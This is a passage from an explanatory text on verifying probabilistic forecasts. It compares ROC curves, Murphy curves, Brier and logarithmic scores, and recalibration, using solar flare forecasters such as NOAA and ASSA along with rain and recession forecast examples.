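Each threshold gives one point, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. At a threshold of 40%, C's forecasts give alarms on all 30 rainy days and 10 of the 70 dry ones, so C has a false alarm rate of 14% and a hit rate of 100%. B's rates are 36% and 83%. A's forecasts give an alarm either every day or never, so A's curve is the diagonal from bottom left to top right, which means no discrimination between rainy and dry days.

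Curves closer to the top left corner are better. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen event day had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen other day, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.93 for C.

D's ROC curve is identical to C's because the curve depends only on the order of the forecasts. A user who relied on it would not know that flares occur only 75% of the time when D forecasts 95%. For the same reason, the AUC is unsuitable as an overall measure of forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* cites an example in which deliberately wrong probabilities have a higher expected AUC than the true ones.

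NOAA has the best ROC curve and ASSA the worst, with SIDC and MCSTAT about equal between them. The paper's curves use forecasts recalibrated with PAV, which removes dents where higher forecasts happened to be followed by flares less often than lower ones.

The Murphy curve shows how well the forecasts serve users with different thresholds. Its height at a threshold t is

2 × (average expense − average expense with perfect forecasts) / loss,

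for a user whose cost divided by loss is t. Lower is better. For example, A costs the user with a threshold of 40% an average of 30 a day, compared with 12 for perfect forecasts, so A's curve has a height of 2 × 18/100 = 0.36 there. At a threshold of 50%, the height equals the share of days on which the user takes the wrong action.

The area under the Murphy curve is the Brier score. To see why, set the loss to 1 and suppose the forecast is p. If the event does not happen, every user with a threshold t below p has wasted a cost of t. If it does happen, every user with a threshold above p has lost 1 when protection would have cost t. Twice the total over all thresholds is

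no event: 2 × ∫₀ᵖ t dt = p²
event: 2 × ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²,

which are the two Brier penalties. The Brier score therefore gives equal weight to all thresholds between 0 and 1. Only about a fifth of that weight goes to thresholds between 0.01 and 0.2, the range that *GenCast* describes as typical for severe weather. For users in that range B is never worse than D and sometimes better, although D has the better Brier score.

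NOAA's Murphy curve is below ASSA's at every threshold, so every user should prefer NOAA to ASSA on this record. It is also below SIDC's at almost every threshold. The curves for MCSTAT and ASSA cross, with MCSTAT better at thresholds up to about 30% and ASSA better above 50%. A user whose protection costs little compared with the loss it prevents should therefore choose MCSTAT over ASSA, even though ASSA has the better Brier score.

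MCSTAT's Murphy curve is high mainly at thresholds where its overforecasting causes unnecessary protection, and ASSA's is high because its forecasts separate flare days from quiet ones poorly. The curves alone do not show these causes, so the other two plots are needed to tell them apart.

The paper proves that two calibrated forecasters' ROC curves cross as many times as their Murphy curves do. The curves for C and E cross once on each plot, at a threshold of 50% on the Murphy plot. If the curves don't cross, the same forecaster is better on both plots. That forecaster is also more refined, a strict form of sharpness that requires more than a larger variance.

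Medical researchers do the same calculation when they evaluate predictions of a patient's risk. They call the result net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t/(1 − t).

N is the number of patients, and t is the risk above which a doctor would treat. With t = 10%, treating one patient correctly justifies up to nine unnecessary treatments. In the cost-loss model, the saving compared with never protecting is N × loss × (1 − t) × net benefit. C's forecasts give 30 true positives and 10 false positives at a threshold of 40%, so the net benefit is 0.233. The saving is 1,400, because the expense falls from 3,000 to 1,600.

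### ASSA's infinite logarithmic score

ASSA's logarithmic score is infinite because it gave a probability of zero to at least one outcome that occurred. The average stays infinite however good the other forecasts are. Under the Brier score, each such forecast adds at most 1/577, or about 0.0017, to the average.

The logarithmic score can also be written as a total over users' thresholds, but with weights proportional to 1/[t(1 − t)] instead of equal ones. A threshold of 1% gets about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%, and the weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* recounts the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that this makes it "an unforgivable sin" to forecast 0% for an event that then happens. The objection is reasonable for a user with a threshold of 40%, who would have acted the same way on a forecast of 5%. It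 is weaker for a user with a threshold of 1%, who would have acted differently.

Recalibration would give ASSA a finite logarithmic score of 0.529, since flares did sometimes follow its lowest forecasts.

For flares of class M or stronger, the rankings by Brier score and logarithmic score differ even more. The Japanese forecaster NICT gives only yes-or-no forecasts, which the evaluators treated as probabilities of 100% and 0%. Out of 17 forecasters, it had by far the best Brier score, but its logarithmic score was infinite, the worst possible. Its Murphy curve was the lowest of the four examined at most thresholds, so its confident forecasts would have served most users well. But only about 15 of the 431 days had such a flare, so a few different outcomes could have changed the ranking.

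### Yes-or-no scores hide a choice of user

Camporeale and Berger (2025) conclude in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* that NOAA's forecasts do not outperform simple baselines, such as persistence, which predicts a flare tomorrow if there was one today. Their record covers 9,828 days, with M-class flares on 20.6% of them and X-class flares on 2.6%.

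For M-class flares a day ahead, NOAA's forecasts were generally well calibrated and had the best Brier score and AUC. Camporeale and Berger discount the Brier score because it tends to be low for rare events. But flares are equally rare for all forecasters scored on the same days, so rarity cannot explain why NOAA ranked first. Camporeale and Berger base their verdict more on scores for yes-or-no forecasts, which they first calculated by treating probabilities of at least 50% as "yes".

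A threshold of 50% is right only for a user whose protection costs half as much as the loss. The paper's figures for X-class flares make it possible to estimate what two users would have paid, if each loses 100 when a flare occurs without protection:

| Cost of protection | Never protecting | Following persistence | Following NOAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,400 | 21,300 | 18,100 |
| 50 | 25,400 | 32,800 | 26,000 |

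The user whose protection costs 5 acts on NOAA forecasts of 5% or more. About 93% of these alarms are false, but the user still saves over a quarter of the expense of never protecting. The user whose protection costs 50 does slightly worse with NOAA than with no forecasts, because NOAA is overconfident about X-class flares, which followed only 39% of its forecasts of 50% or more. Persistence beats NOAA on most of the yes-or-no scores at the 50% threshold, but it costs both users more.

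Camporeale and Berger also looked for the threshold with the best true skill statistic, which is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. They found 20% for M-class flares a day ahead and 5% for X-class flares, and took such low values as evidence of poor calibration, on the grounds that a calibrated forecaster's best threshold should be near 50%. Leka and colleagues say instead that it is usually close to the base rate, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose the base rate is o, and a user adds alarms on days with a calibrated forecast of p. The hit rate rises in proportion to p/o and the false alarm rate in proportion to (1 − p)/(1 − o). The difference improves when

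p/o > (1 − p)/(1 − o), or
p > o.

The best threshold for a calibrated forecaster is therefore the base rate. The values of 20% and 5% are close to what we would expect from calibrated forecasts, since NOAA's forecasters use no probability between 2% and 5% for X-class flares.

The true skill statistic represents a user whose threshold equals the base rate. Forecasts also have their greatest economic value at this threshold (*Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events*, 2023). In that paper's comparison of several heavy-rain forecast products one to three days ahead, one product was more valuable for users with thresholds near the base rate, while another suited users whose protection cost almost as much as the loss.

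In the comparison by Leka and colleagues, MCSTAT ranked near the top on the true skill statistic for flares of class M or stronger, but near the bottom on the Appleman score. The rankings differ because the two scores suit users with different priorities. The Appleman score counts missed flares and false alarms equally. Because flares occurred on only 3.6% of days, the true skill statistic gives a missed flare about 27 times the weight of a false alarm, so it favours forecasters who predict too many flares.

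Astronauts may have very low probability thresholds for taking shelter. Camporeale and Berger examined days that followed more than 30 days without an X-class flare. Treating NOAA forecasts of 5% or more as alarms caught 56 of the 66 flare days and gave 1,257 false alarms, which Camporeale and Berger consider too unreliable for human spaceflight. By the cost-loss rule, acting on these alarms is better than never sheltering if the cost of sheltering is less than 56/1,313, or 4.3%, of the loss it would prevent. But flares also occurred on 10 of the 5,745 days without an alarm, so a crew whose threshold is below 0.17% should shelter every day, with or without an alarm. The calculation leaves out the danger, which Camporeale and Berger also raise, that mission planners stop responding after so many false alarms.

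### Calibrated but vague, or sharp but miscalibrated?

Pohle argues that forecasters may often face a trade-off between more resolution and less miscalibration. A user who has to take the forecasts as issued can face the same choice. If the options are D and one of the vaguer, calibrated forecasters, the answer depends on the threshold:

| User's threshold | A or D? | B or D? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | No difference | No difference |
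| 10% to 20% | No difference | B |
| 20% to 75% | D | D |
| 75% to 95% | A | B |
| Above 95% | No difference | No difference |

D is better for a wide range of users, but they need to know that their decision threshold is outside the ranges where D's errors change decisions. A user who knows nothing about the forecasters' errors has good reason to choose the calibrated forecaster, since following its forecasts should lead to no greater average loss than ignoring them.

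Recalibrating D turns it into C, which is at least as good as A and B for every user. A user who has D's past record can recalibrate it themselves by treating 95% as 75%. More generally, a recalibrated forecast is at least as good as the original for every user, as long as the relationship between forecasts and outcomes stays the same.

As issued, the MCSTAT and ASSA flare forecasts suit different users. After recalibration, every user should prefer MCSTAT, because its Brier score would be lower (0.159 against ASSA's 0.176) and its recalibrated ROC curve is above ASSA's. As with the recalibrated Niamey forecasts, these figures are somewhat optimistic.

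Forecasts of American recessions involve a similar choice. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* compares the average forecast of a professional panel with the forecasts of one frequent participant over 61 quarters. One quarter ahead, the average was less well calibrated (miscalibration of 0.045 against 0.019), but it had higher discrimination (0.104 against 0.053) and a better Brier score (0.118 against 0.143). Someone choosing by calibration alone would have picked the individual participant, whose forecasts were less informative.

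Recalibration is harder when the event is rare. X-class flares occurred on only 254 days in the 26 years that Camporeale and Berger studied, and NOAA gave a probability of 50% or more on only about 50 days. Flare activity also rises and falls over a cycle of about 11 years, so a correction estimated near the peak may not suit quieter years. In such cases a user may have to choose between the forecasts without recalibrating them.

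Recalibration would also do little for the machine-learning model in *SHAPE* (2026), which forecasts flares of class M or stronger. In a test on past data, its expected calibration error was only 0.023, but its Brier score was just 16% better than climatology's.
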